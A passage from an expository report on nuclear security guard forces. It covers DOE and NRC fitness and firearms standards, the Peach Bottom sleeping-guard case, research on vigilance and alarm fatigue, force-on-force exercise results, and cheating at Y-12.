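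Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, also argued, in reply to Sagan, that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a large one does. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Bunn added that a large force can also survive a traitor in a fight. If one guard joins three attackers, a force of five is left fighting four against four, while a force of 20 still has 19 against four.

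Bunn also questioned Sagan's illustration of guards relying on each other. In Sagan's model, each added guard cut every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was worthless. If each added guard instead made the others 5 percent less effective than before, the force would quickly approach full effectiveness and stay there. No public data show which assumption is closer to the truth, and Bunn suggested using results from mock attacks to find out.

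The speed of hiring may matter more than the number of guards. Bunn acknowledged that rushed hiring could mean weaker background checks, lower standards and shorter training, and cited interviews suggesting that all of this had happened at some American reactors after the 2001 attacks. Suppose the 51 extra guards in the example joined after hurried checks and were twice as likely as the others to be insiders, and that one insider in three could recruit a partner. The chance that insiders could act would then be 5.5 percent, slightly higher than with single posts.

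The extra guards would also cost about $7.7 million a year at $150,000 each. A site with a limited budget should pair guards first at the few posts where one person could cause an irreversible loss, and hire guards no faster than it can vet them.

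## Training and weapons qualification

Armed guards at nuclear sites have to pass medical, fitness and firearms tests, and repeat them for as long as they carry a weapon, because a guard who passes vetting may still be too slow or too poor a shot to stop an attack. DOE sets the standards for contractors' guards at its own sites, and the NRC sets them for commercial plants.

### What DOE requires

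Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force Personnel* (2013), unarmed security officers check badges, escort visitors and assess alarms. They have no power of arrest. Armed officers belong to one of three fitness grades, depending on how far they may have to move in an attack:

- Fixed-post officers must be able to take cover, shoot from several positions and handcuff a suspect. They don't have to run, but they may staff only posts that they are not expected to leave.
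- Mobile officers, who respond to alarms on foot or by vehicle, must run half a mile within 4 minutes 40 seconds. They must also get up from lying face down and cover 40 yards within 8.5 seconds.
- Officers whose posts require a lot of tactical movement on foot must run a mile within 8 minutes 30 seconds and finish the dash within 8 seconds. Members of special response teams, which retake lost material, must meet this standard and pass an advanced tactical course.

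These times are modest. The half-mile standard works out to a jog of about 6.4 miles an hour, and the rule doesn't require officers to run in body armor or with a rifle, although a site can add tests of its own. The guards in the worked case took 240 seconds to arrive. In that time, a mobile officer who barely met the standard would cover about 750 yards, and probably less in armor.

A doctor examines armed officers every year and unarmed officers every two years. Armed officers need good hearing, depth perception and color vision, and lung capacity of at least 90 percent of the predicted value. They have an electrocardiogram when hired and every year from the age of 40, and an exercise stress test every two years from 50. An officer hurt in approved training can keep base pay for up to a year, which gives officers less reason to hide an injury.

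Most officers don't run each year, because they pass if the doctor judges from the examination and earlier results that they could. Each site must still test a random 10 percent of its mobile and advanced officers, and neither the officers nor the doctor may know who was chosen until the doctor has made a judgment. An officer with a one-in-ten chance each year has about a 35 percent chance of going ten years without being picked.

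If fewer than 90 percent of the selected officers in a grade pass on the first attempt, the site must test everyone in that grade for at least a year, and continue until 95 percent pass. In a grade with 50 officers, the sample is so small that a single failure triggers this requirement.

Armed officers must qualify with their main weapons every six months, in daylight and in reduced light, by reaching a set score on a timed course. For machine guns and other weapons assigned to a particular post, they only have to show that they can operate the weapon safely and accurately, and they can do some of this on a simulator.

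### What the NRC requires

According to the text on FindLaw, each owner of a commercial nuclear plant designs a fitness test that reflects conditions at its site, and the NRC approves it, so there is no national running standard. The firearms rules are more specific. They require three courses a year for each weapon: a day course, a night course, and a tactical course that reproduces the plant's lighting, heights and fields of fire.

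| | DOE contractor guards | Commercial power plant guards |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight, with glasses if needed | 20/25 in the better eye, 20/40 in the other | 20/30 in the better eye, 20/40 in the other |
| Fitness test | Fixed times for running and a 40-yard dash, except at fixed posts | Test designed by the owner and approved by the NRC |
| Who takes it | New officers, a random 10 percent each year, and anyone whose fitness the doctor doubts | All armed officers every year |
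| Firearms qualification | Every six months, in daylight and reduced light | Every year, by day, by night and on a tactical course |
| Passing score | Set in each DOE-approved course | 70 percent with handgun and shotgun, 80 percent with rifle or enhanced weapons and on the tactical course |
| Range sessions | At least one every six months | About one every four months |
| Written exam | Left to the site's training program | Every year for armed officers, with a passing score of 80 percent |
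| Team drills | Type and frequency set by the site, with federal approval | One every quarter for each person with a role in the response plan |
| Mock attacks | Type and frequency set by the site, with federal approval | One every year for each person with a role in the response plan |

DOE tests shooting more often than the NRC does, and its fitness standard is the same at every site. The NRC is stricter about team practice because its rule applies to each person on each shift. Without such a rule, a site can hold a mock attack every year and still leave out many of its officers. A 2004 DOE review found that the average officer was likely to take part in a mock attack only every four to six years, which DOE's security office considered inadequate.

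Before joining a plant's response team, a guard must also complete at least 40 hours of on-the-job training in subjects such as tactical movement, communications and use of force. These requirements may change as the NRC rewrites its rules. In September 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* described the agency as nearly done proposing the new versions.

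### What a range score predicts

A range score measures how well someone shoots on a known course. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Weapons Qualification Criteria* sets out courses for guards at private sites with Category I material. In one stage of one course, the guard stands three yards from the target, draws a handgun and fires two rounds within three seconds, and does this three times. The guard knows the distance and the number of shots in advance, and the target doesn't move or return fire.

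Police officers who pass a range test shoot far less accurately in real fights. New York City officers had to qualify on a range, but a 2008 RAND evaluation of the department's firearms training reported that they hit with about 18 percent of their shots in gunfights between 1998 and 2006. When the suspect didn't shoot back, they hit with about 30 percent.

Patrol officers are an imperfect comparison for nuclear guards. A passing score of 70 percent counts points, so it doesn't mean 70 percent of shots would hit a person. Patrol officers mostly fire handguns in encounters they didn't expect, while plant guards may fire rifles from practiced positions. Plant guards may therefore shoot more accurately, but they might also face several trained attackers with automatic weapons, which few patrol officers do.

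Planners need a hit rate to calculate the probability of neutralization, but range scores can overstate how accurately guards shoot under stress. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of hitting, a guard needs 1.4 shots on average to hit an attacker. At 18 percent, the guard needs 5.6. At one aimed shot every two seconds, that takes about 11 seconds instead of three, and the attacker can shoot during that time too. If stress reduces the attackers' accuracy equally, the guards' chance of winning may not change much, but the fight will last longer and reinforcements will have more time to arrive. Lowering the hit rate for only one side will give a very different result.

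Someone who can't load a rifle, clear a jam or hit a still target in daylight is unlikely to manage it under fire, so qualification helps identify people who should not carry a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a guard would perform well in an attack, because the test doesn't cover moving under fire, telling attackers from colleagues or deciding whether to shoot.

In a 1993 Federal Register notice, the NRC argued that guards at private sites with Category I material needed better weapon-handling skills for a tactical fight. At the time, their yearly daytime test used a standard police course for handguns and a target-shooting course for rifles, or an equivalent of either. The tactical course for power plants also makes the test more like the job. A site could compare its guards' range scores with their results in mock attacks. If the best shots did no better than the others, that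 would be a reason to spend more training time on something other than marksmanship.

### Training guards more like soldiers

In June 2004, DOE's security office concluded from a classified review of six sites that the department's guards had traditionally trained mainly for industrial security and keeping order, and were poorly prepared to fight a paramilitary group. GAO later summarized the findings. The review recommended that guards learn to move, shoot and communicate as small units, and that they face more frequent and demanding mock attacks.

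A working group turned this into proposals in August 2004, including stricter medical and fitness standards, more tactical training and reorganization into units that would stay together. The Deputy Secretary of Energy endorsed the proposals in January 2005, and they formed the basis of the "elite force" that became the Tactical Response Force. Officials expected the full change to take about five years because they had to revise DOE's own rules, its contracts with guard companies and the companies' agreements with the unions. Some also saw DOE's safety policies as an obstacle to realistic training.

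Older officers were the most likely to fail a tougher fitness test, because aerobic fitness generally declines with age and DOE's running times are the same at 25 and 55. Site officials worried about those who had served for years, and wanted a way for them to change jobs or retire "with a sense of dignity". One guard company already had a program that found such officers other work and protected their income, but it was paying out far more than it took in.

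Holding every officer to one demanding fitness standard makes a force more flexible, because any officer can fill any post or join a counterattack. It also excludes people whose experience would be valuable at a gate or in an alarm station, where the work doesn't require running. Matching the standard to the post keeps those people but limits where a commander can send them. GAO found very few fixed-post officers at the five energy research and cleanup sites it visited, because they could do so little else.

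DOE eventually chose to base the fitness standard on the officer's post. In 2012 it proposed updating the qualification criteria and clarifying the rules on remedial training, according to its *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force* (2013). The running times are still the ones GAO described in 2005, when every armed officer had to meet one of two standards. Fixed-post officers no longer have to run, and most others can qualify on a doctor's judgment. The NNSA may set tougher fitness requirements for its own sites, but the national rule requires fewer officers to run than it did when DOE proposed the elite force.

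### GAO's 2005 fieldwork

GAO's visits to the five sites provide the most detailed public account of how such standards worked in practice. GAO interviewed 105 officers, about a tenth of the guards there, and checked their training records. It chose the officers at random so that managers couldn't pick them, but warned that their answers don't represent the whole force.

Of the 105 officers, 102 said they and their colleagues understood what to do in an attack, 91 thought they had the necessary teamwork, and 65 rated their force's readiness as high. But 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the larger group of attackers in DOE's 2004 threat. A guard's opinion of the force's readiness is therefore of little use unless the question specifies the attackers.

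According to the records, all but two of the officers had met the fitness standard, and those two were on medical restriction. GAO found, however, that another officer listed as passing had run too slowly. Forty-three officers said they lacked adequate firearms training, and 13 of them fired their weapons only when they had to qualify. Forty-two, including 16 members of special response teams, complained that they lacked chances to practice moving and shooting as a unit.

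Equipment was a bigger problem. Sixty-six of the 105 officers, at all five sites, said they didn't always have dependable radios. Twenty-nine mentioned poor reception in some places and 23 mentioned battery problems. Managers said that improvements were under way and that officers also had telephones and pagers, though these are hard to use in a gunfight.

Radio reliability directly affects a site's calculated effectiveness. In the worked example, the alarm reached the responders 95 percent of the time. If that fell to 80 percent, the probability of interruption would drop from 0.70 to 0.59 and effectiveness from 0.56 to 0.47, even if every guard were fit and a good shot. GAO's interviews don't show how often messages failed, so a site would have to test its own radios to find its own rate.

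### How standards slip

Twenty-six of the 105 officers had not requalified with their rifles within the required six months. Eight officers at one site were two to five months late, seven of them because the firing range had closed after an accidental shot injured an officer. DOE allowed officers to qualify elsewhere, but the site had stopped all firearms training. A site with only one range should arrange in advance to use another.

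In July 2003, one site obtained a waiver from issuing body armor to most of its ordinary armed officers. It cited heat, weight and cost, and argued that officers could take cover behind natural and man-made barriers. Heat injuries are a real danger, but the site could have kept the armor near the posts, as DOE's manual allowed. By 2005 the site was reviewing the waiver because DOE had raised the threat that sites had to plan for. Waivers can be reasonable, as when the NRC temporarily exempted plants from some training deadlines during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Power Reactor Training and Qualification for Personnel Performing Security Duties*). A waiver should have an end date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

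Heavy overtime, such as DOE's guards worked after the 2001 attacks, also leaves less time for training. Managers who are short of people tend to cancel drills rather than leave posts empty, because an empty post is obvious at once and a canceled drill may not matter until an attack. Protecting training time is fairly cheap. If each officer trained for another 80 hours a year, ten round-the-clock posts would need about 54 officers instead of 52, which would cost roughly $380,000 more a year.

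DOE gives an officer two attempts at each firearms qualification. An officer who fails both loses the authority to carry a weapon until remedial training is complete, and then gets two more attempts. Even if the training didn't help, an officer with a 50 percent chance of passing each attempt would pass within four attempts 94 percent of the time. DOE limits repeated retests by refusing a fourth round of remedial training to anyone who needed it for the same weapon in three consecutive six-month periods. That limit would rarely affect this officer, who would have a 25 percent chance of needing remedial training in each period and about a 1.6 percent chance of needing it in any given three in a row.

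A force in which everyone eventually qualifies can therefore include many guards who shoot unreliably. The share who pass on the first attempt is more informative. DOE already uses first-attempt results to decide when a site must give everyone the running test, and sites could track first-attempt firearms results too.

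## Keeping guards awake and alert

A guard who passes every firearms and fitness test can still fall asleep on duty. In the worked case, guards took an average of 240 seconds to arrive. If waking up added a minute, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.70 to 0.57 and effectiveness from 0.56 to 0.46.

The best-documented example is Peach Bottom, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In 2007 Exelon owned the plant and the private security company Wackenhut supplied its guards.

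### The first warning

In a March 2007 letter to the NRC inspectors stationed at the plant, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote that overtime and 12-hour shifts had exhausted the guards, and that they took naps of ten minutes or more and woke each other to answer radio checks. He suggested that the NRC use cameras to watch the guard towers and staging areas, and asked it not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter. POGO (2007) later told the NRC's chairman that guards still at the plant were too afraid of retaliation to report the problem themselves.

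The NRC Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the agency's own conduct, found that the regional office held two meetings about the letter and decided that it raised no immediate safety issue. Staff had never confirmed earlier complaints from the plant, and one engineer admitted that this may have made him less sensitive to the new one. He also thought the letter contradicted itself, because it said that guards saw colleagues asleep in the towers but also that the sleepers were out of sight. Nobody asked the letter's writer to explain, and he told the inspector general that he could have named guards who would confirm his account.

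On April 30 the office passed the complaint to Exelon. NRC guidance told staff not to do this with allegations against a plant's own managers, and the letter alleged that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping. The office also left out the advice to watch the staging areas and the detail about guards waking each other.

Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, but nobody from the team that was sleeping, which was off duty at the time. They never visited the room where the team slept. On May 30 Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the complaint, citing its radio checks, a rule that guards stand up about every 15 minutes, and two supervisor visits per shift. The NRC's reviewers knew that supervisors couldn't surprise a guard in a tower, because they had to knock. The reviewers made one phone call, about the radio checks, and the NRC closed the file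 on August 22.

NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) identified another missed chance. Four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at the plant on April 30, but nobody asked them to look for sleeping guards. The review team doubted that a more thorough inquiry would have changed the outcome. The team may be right about interviews, because the guards kept denying everything even after the NRC had seen them on video. But the letter had recommended cameras, and video finally settled the matter.

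### What the videos showed

One guard had been filming his colleagues since March 12, before the letter arrived. In June he told a supervisor about the videos, and his supervisors told him to stop bringing video devices into the plant. On September 10 a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, called the NRC and said he had video of inattentive guards. The reporter gave fewer details than the letter had, but this time the regional office treated the matter as potentially significant the same day.

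Exelon also briefed its guards that day on staying alert. When NRC inspectors arrived unannounced at three the next morning, every guard they saw appeared attentive. A week later Exelon suspended plant access for the guard who did the filming, citing procedure violations and concerns about his trustworthiness.

The videos showed ten guards from one team on four dates between March and August. The NRC called them "inattentive", its usual term for guards who are asleep or appear to be. They were in the "ready room", where armed responders wait between patrols and may read or relax as long as they can respond at once. On March 12, five of them were inattentive at the same time.

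The first inspection report, enclosed in a letter to senators from the NRC (2008), found several reasons nobody had stopped them. The door was locked and a file cabinet blocked the only window, so supervisors couldn't make surprise visits. The room was dim, noisy and poorly ventilated, and some guards sat there for much of a 12-hour shift. In April a plant committee had rejected $150,000 of renovations. At least two supervisors heard about the sleeping and took no proper action.

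Excessive overtime was probably not the main cause of the sleeping in this room. None of the ten guards had worked more than 12.5 hours on the day of the filming or 57 hours that week, against limits of 16 and 72. They slept on duty both by day and by night, and at various points in their shifts. Fatigue may still have contributed, because payroll records don't show how much they had slept at home.

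That report concluded that the sleeping had not significantly weakened the plant's security, because these guards were a reserve and others would have fought first. The NRC's follow-up inspection (2007) was more critical, finding that the plant had fallen below its required minimum of available responders. In its public defense, the NRC argued that security relies on layers, so "a sleeping guard does not mean an entire plant is at risk." That argument is reasonable for one guard who dozes off but weaker for five responders asleep in one room, because whatever lets one of them sleep also affects the others.

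In January 2009 the NRC proposed a $65,000 penalty, less than half the cost of the rejected renovation. Its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records that guards had been deliberately inattentive and deliberately failed to report it.

Exelon had already ended Wackenhut's contract at Peach Bottom and begun employing the guards itself in November 2007. It later did the same at all ten of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations* (2009). A senator's remarks in Three Mile Island Alert's *Agency missed sleeping guards* suggest that many of the guards stayed on under Exelon. The same article reports that the plant also put cameras in the ready room and began rotating guards between posts. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much the change of employer mattered.

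### Other cases

The NRC had already ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The next year it fined the plant's previous owner $50,000, partly because guards had been sleeping too, according to a letter that an advocacy group sent to the NRC.

Wackenhut also supplied the guards at Turkey Point in Florida, where a 2006 investigation found that guards had been willfully inattentive. In April 2008 the NRC proposed a $130,000 fine. In 2007 a resident inspector at Indian Point in New York found an inattentive guard at an entrance to the protected area on a Sunday afternoon, according to an internal NRC message. An NRC list of security findings includes many entries for inattentive officers and for armed responders who could not respond immediately.

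A manager making a spot check found a security camera operator asleep for 15 minutes during his sixth night shift in a row, according to Peninsula, a firm that advises employers. The operator denied it, saying he had closed his dry eyes on medical advice. A British employment tribunal held that he was asleep, as Irwin Mitchell's *Sleeping at work* explains, but ruled his dismissal unfair.

### Why attention fades

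Even rested people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times each half hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the fourth.

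A guard's task is harder in one way than that of Mackworth's volunteers, who knew that a signal would come every few minutes. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by asking people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

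Lack of sleep makes this worse, and people underestimate how much. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers who spent only six hours a night in bed for two weeks ended up with about as many lapses of attention as people who had been awake all night, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepier than at the start. A review the same year by Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker found that the risk of workplace accidents and injuries was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 36 percent higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. The review's figures come mostly from industrial workers, so they apply only roughly to guards.

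### Ignored alarms at Y-12

Guards can be awake and still react slowly. When the three protesters cut through Y-12's fences before dawn in July 2012, sensors detected them. DOE's inspector general found that frequent false alarms had made guards slow to take the signals seriously, and that broken cameras kept them from checking the cause. Guards inside the uranium building heard hammering and assumed it was maintenance. The first officer sent to investigate did not notice the protesters until they approached his vehicle, and he failed to take control of the scene until others arrived.

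Guards can learn from experience to ignore alarms. Suppose a site has 100 false alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years. Only about one alarm in 365,000 is real, so an operator who dismissed them all would almost never be wrong. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about 90 percent of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter.

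### Limits on working hours

Since 2009 the NRC's Part 26 has limited guards at nuclear power plants to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must generally have ten hours off between shifts. Guards on 12-hour shifts normally need an average of three days off a week, which allows 48 hours of work. Alternatively, the plant's owner can keep each guard's average to 54 hours a week over six weeks. In March 2009, before the rule took effect, *Peter Stockton's comments to the NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar* reported that guards at several plants thought their employers were taking it seriously.

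Guards who work within the limits can still be tired. Someone with ten hours off and an hour's drive each way has eight hours left for meals, family and sleep, and may well sleep six or less. Guards can also fall asleep on duty without breaking any limit, as happened at Peach Bottom. The rule is useful mainly because it stops managers from filling vacancies with unlimited overtime. The Pantex replacements worked 72 hours a week, the most Part 26 allows in any week.

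In June 2026 the NRC proposed an exception for events that force staff to stay on site, with alternative controls on their hours. Owners would also stop sending the agency yearly reports on fatigue management. The exception is sensible for a hurricane, when relief guards can't reach the plant. Ending the reports would reduce paperwork but make it harder for outsiders to see which plants rely on long hours.

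### Shorter watches

Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest continued to miss about as few signals as in their first half hour. This matters most for alarm operators, whose job is to notice signals. Adding a second operator just to allow such rests would take about five more employees and cost roughly $770,000 a year. Having the operator swap places with a trained guard at a gate or on patrol instead would cost almost nothing.

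Responders in a ready room don't have to detect anything, so they mainly need light, fresh air and a reason to move. Rotating them between the ready room and patrol every hour or two would get them moving. The evidence for rotation among guards is indirect, since the experiments used laboratory tasks, but it is easy to try.

### Surprise checks and test alarms

Checks work only if guards don't know they are coming. Suppose a guard naps for 15 minutes twice in each 12-hour shift, and a supervisor looks in at two random moments. The chance of catching the guard is about 8 percent per shift, but about 70 percent over 14 shifts. If a colleague or a knock on the door wakes the guard first, the chance drops to almost nothing. A camera in the ready room lets the supervisor check without knocking. Peach Bottom's radio checks were also predictable, and Exelon made their order random after the NRC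 pointed this out.

Outside inspectors may have less time to look for sleeping guards. In April 2026 the Commission approved a new approach to security inspections that uses about half the previous resources (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026)). Staff had proposed merging eight of the 11 inspection procedures into two, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. In 2007 none of the procedures told inspectors how to look for sleeping guards, so merging them may make little difference to catching them, but fewer visits at night would make it harder.

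Test alarms make alarms that require a full response less rare. If the site with 100 false alarms a day added two realistic tests, about one alarm in 50 would require one. If it also repaired its sensors and cut false alarms to ten a day, the share would be one in six. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they later became rare. Airports use a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling screeners whether they caught them.

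Test alarms could also teach operators to assume that real alarms are tests. To prevent that, the site should require the same response to every alarm and only afterwards reveal which ones were tests. If armed guards respond to a test, someone has to make sure they don't mistake the tester for an intruder.

### Protected reporting

Peach Bottom's guards were required to report fatigue in themselves and others, but they told inspectors they feared the consequences of doing so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naps Naps* argues that firing anyone who falls asleep forces an honest guard to choose between losing a career and covering up. American aviation regulators handle a similar problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to a NASA program. No public study shows how well this would work for guards.

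A site could start by relieving any guard who reports drowsiness, without punishment, then examining the schedule. It could reserve discipline for guards who plan naps or help others hide them, as the NRC concluded some had at Peach Bottom. Because tired people misjudge how tired they are, supervisors and colleagues would still have to watch for signs of fatigue.

Managers should also be suspicious if nobody reports anything. A force that works nights all year and never records a drowsy guard is more likely to have a reporting problem than to be fully alert. Exelon's investigators instead took the lack of complaints in the company's records as evidence that guards were not afraid to speak up.

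## Testing the force with mock attacks

In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team attacks the real site with simulated weapons, and the guards try to stop it. This tests whether the guards can stop an attack together, which a site may not learn from testing each guard's shooting and fitness, checking that guards are awake and simulating a gunfight on a computer. DOE runs these exercises at its weapons sites, and the NRC has run them at commercial nuclear power plants since 1991.

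### How an exercise works

The organizers first choose a target. At a power plant, this is a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If either of two pumps can keep a reactor cool, the set includes both, and the attackers must disable both to succeed. At a fuel plant with Category I material, the attackers may try to steal the material instead.

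A February 2026 NRC background paper for its commissioners describes how the agency plans its mock attacks. Inspectors spend a week at the plant, touring it, studying the guards' plans and playing out attacks in tabletop drills. They then write scenarios that test the plant's possible weak points, with help from advisers from the military's Special Operations Command. The mock attackers work out the details and rehearse. Meanwhile, the owner can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The exercise follows about two weeks later, and starting in 2027 that gap will be three weeks.

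The mock attackers come from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one team, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. Inspectors and the military advisers supervise both. In 2004 the institute hired Wackenhut to run its team. At the time, Wackenhut's guards protected nearly half the country's plants, so one company was supplying both attackers and defenders.

Both sides fire blanks from weapons that carry lasers, and sensors worn by each person sound an alarm when a beam hits. DOE supplies this gear for NRC-run exercises. Nobody can blow up or wreck real doors and pumps, so controllers follow the players and decide when a simulated charge has worked and who is out of the fight. They can also stop the exercise if someone is about to get hurt.

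The plant still needs real protection during the exercise, so the owner keeps its normal force on duty while a second force takes part. The organizers have to keep the two groups apart, make sure no participant carries live ammunition, and agree on a signal that stops the exercise if a real alarm sounds.

Through 2025, the NRC gave each exercise one of four labels:

- Effective: the guards protected the target set as their plan required.
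- Marginal: the attackers destroyed part of the target set, but the guards kept them from destroying all of it.
- Ineffective: the plan failed, typically because the attackers destroyed the whole set.
- Indeterminate: something distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors couldn't judge it, such as a serious mistake by controllers or guards winning with methods they had never trained to use.

After a mock attack, the guards and inspectors go over what happened. If they find a serious weakness, the owner has to cover it at once, perhaps with an extra guard, until it is permanently fixed. Under the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, an ineffective exercise led to a review of the owner's fixes and another NRC-run exercise. The owner also received a "green" finding, the least serious of four grades, so an ineffective exercise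 had few consequences beyond the work of trying again.

A joint working group found DOE's exercise program largely consistent with the NRC's. The main difference is how the agencies choose scenarios.

| | NRC exercises at power plants, through 2025 | DOE exercises at weapons sites |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the guards | NRC inspectors | DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments |
| Who writes the scenarios | NRC inspectors, after a week on site | The site's own analysts, with approval from a federal official on site |
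| How the team picks one | It writes new scenarios for each inspection | It chooses from the site's catalog of approved scenarios |
| Limit on difficulty | The design basis threat | The design basis threat and a scoring system that caps how complex a scenario can be |
| Who plays the attackers | Teams that the industry manages | Guards from several DOE sites |
| Public results | Yearly counts of each outcome | No regular public count |

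A catalog of attack scenarios makes exercises easier to compare. But the analysts who write it also help design the site's defenses, so they may overlook the same weak point in both jobs.

### What the results show

The yearly figures come from the NRC's reports to Congress: the *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023, its next edition for 2024, and the *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. They cover power plants and the two private fuel plants with Category I material.

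| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 18 | 19 | 18 | 55 |
| Exercises held | 35 | 38 | 33 | 106 |
| Effective | 33 | 34 | 30 | 97 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Indeterminate | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Canceled | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In 2023, guards lost one of the 34 exercises that had a clear result, or 3 percent. With so few exercises, that result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1 percent to 15 percent. If the true rate were 15 percent, 34 exercises would produce no more than one loss about 3 percent of the time. If it were 0.1 percent, they would produce at least one loss about 3 percent of the time.

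Guards lost three of 101 decided exercises over the three years, which narrows the plausible range for the failure rate to between 0.6 and 8.4 percent. This calculation counts the marginal exercise as a win and assumes that the exercises were independent and equally likely to end in failure. It leaves out the five indeterminate exercises, and counting them all as losses would raise the failure rate to 7.5 percent. The 2023 wins include a repeat inspection, which is weaker evidence than a first attempt because the plant had a chance to fix its problems.

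The record was much worse in the 1990s. According to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. At 27 of them, or 47 percent, the mock attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown. The drop since then is far too large to be chance, and Lyman, a critic of the agency, agrees that plants have improved significantly. He estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC's figures, three losses in 55 inspections, are at the low end of that range.

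An owner learns much less from exercises about a single plant. Suppose a plant's guards would lose one attack in five. They would win a single exercise 80 percent of the time and both of two exercises 64 percent of the time. Over three inspections in nine years, they would have a 51 percent chance of a perfect record with one exercise per inspection and a 26 percent chance with two.

### Why an exercise is easier than an attack

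The owner knows when the exercise will take place and can prepare for it. Lyman writes that plants strengthened their security before the tests in the 1990s and still lost nearly half of them. GAO's 2003 review of the program found that plants had used more guards in exercises than on a normal day, and that the attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics and sometimes carried rubber guns. The NRC redesigned the program in 2004 but still had to tell owners the dates in advance, because a plant needs notice to assemble a second guard force.

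In the worked case from earlier sections, the site would stop 56 percent of real attacks on an ordinary day but could stop 84 percent in an exercise its guards had prepared for. Suppose guards who expect an attack miss no alarms, so detection rises from 0.9 to 1, and respond in 180 seconds instead of 240. The site would then stop 71 percent. If the owner also put its best officers on the exercise shift, raising their chance of winning the fight from 0.8 to 0.95, the share would reach 84 percent.

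Safety rules and simulated weapons can distort the result in either direction. Attackers may lose surprise while they wait for a controller to approve a simulated explosion, and guards can't shoot through a thin door because the lasers that stand in for bullets won't pass through it. Both attackers and guards take more risks when they know they won't die. The NRC's staff have acknowledged that simulations and time-outs can skew the outcome. They plan to stop live testing of a few tactics that they can't simulate fairly, and to look for weaknesses to those tactics in other inspections.

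Guards in an exercise also know that the attack will come within a certain period and that the next alarm is probably real. A real attack would come after months in which nearly every alarm was false. A scheduled exercise would probably not have revealed the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, because they would have had good reason to stay awake that day.

For these reasons, the 3 percent failure rate is better read as the share of exercises that guards lose when they are ready. An unexpected attack could be considerably more likely to succeed.

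### Cheating at Y-12

In June 2003, Y-12's guards won all four scenarios of a mock attack, although computer simulations had predicted they would lose two. The site's federal manager was suspicious and asked DOE's inspector general to investigate. In January 2004 the inspector general reported that two guards had seen the simulations of the scenarios shortly before the test, and called the results tainted and unreliable.

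Current and former guards also described cheating at Oak Ridge, the complex that includes Y-12, going back to the mid-1980s. They told investigators that guards had learned which building the attackers would target, that supervisors had swapped in stronger officers, and that some players had disabled their laser sensors so that hits wouldn't register. These accounts are weaker evidence than the finding about 2003 because they rely on memories up to two decades old. But the methods they describe are simple, and an organizer can guard against them, for example by having a controller test every sensor just before the start and again at the end.

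The second case involved a written test of the guards' security knowledge, which DOE inspectors were sent to give after the three protesters broke into Y-12 in July 2012. Before the guards took it, an inspector found a copy with the answers in a guard's patrol vehicle. That October, DOE's inspector general confirmed that supervisors and officers the test was meant to examine had received it in advance.

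Both leaks began with people who had a legitimate reason to see the material. Someone at the site has to know the plan for an exercise to keep the exercise safe, and someone has to check that an exam's questions fit the site. Organizers can limit the damage by telling as few people as possible, keeping anyone who knows the plan out of the guards' chain of command until the exercise ends, and choosing the final scenario on the day from several prepared ones. The mismatch with the simulations exposed the 2003 leak, so it is worth recording a prediction before every exercise and investigating any result that differs greatly from it, even a better one.

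### Who should run the exercises

In the late 1990s the industry proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's testing team, called the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". According to Lyman, the agency was on its way to adopting it when the September 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005 Congress added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act, requiring the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The NRC must also mitigate, as it determines necessary and appropriate, "any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results".

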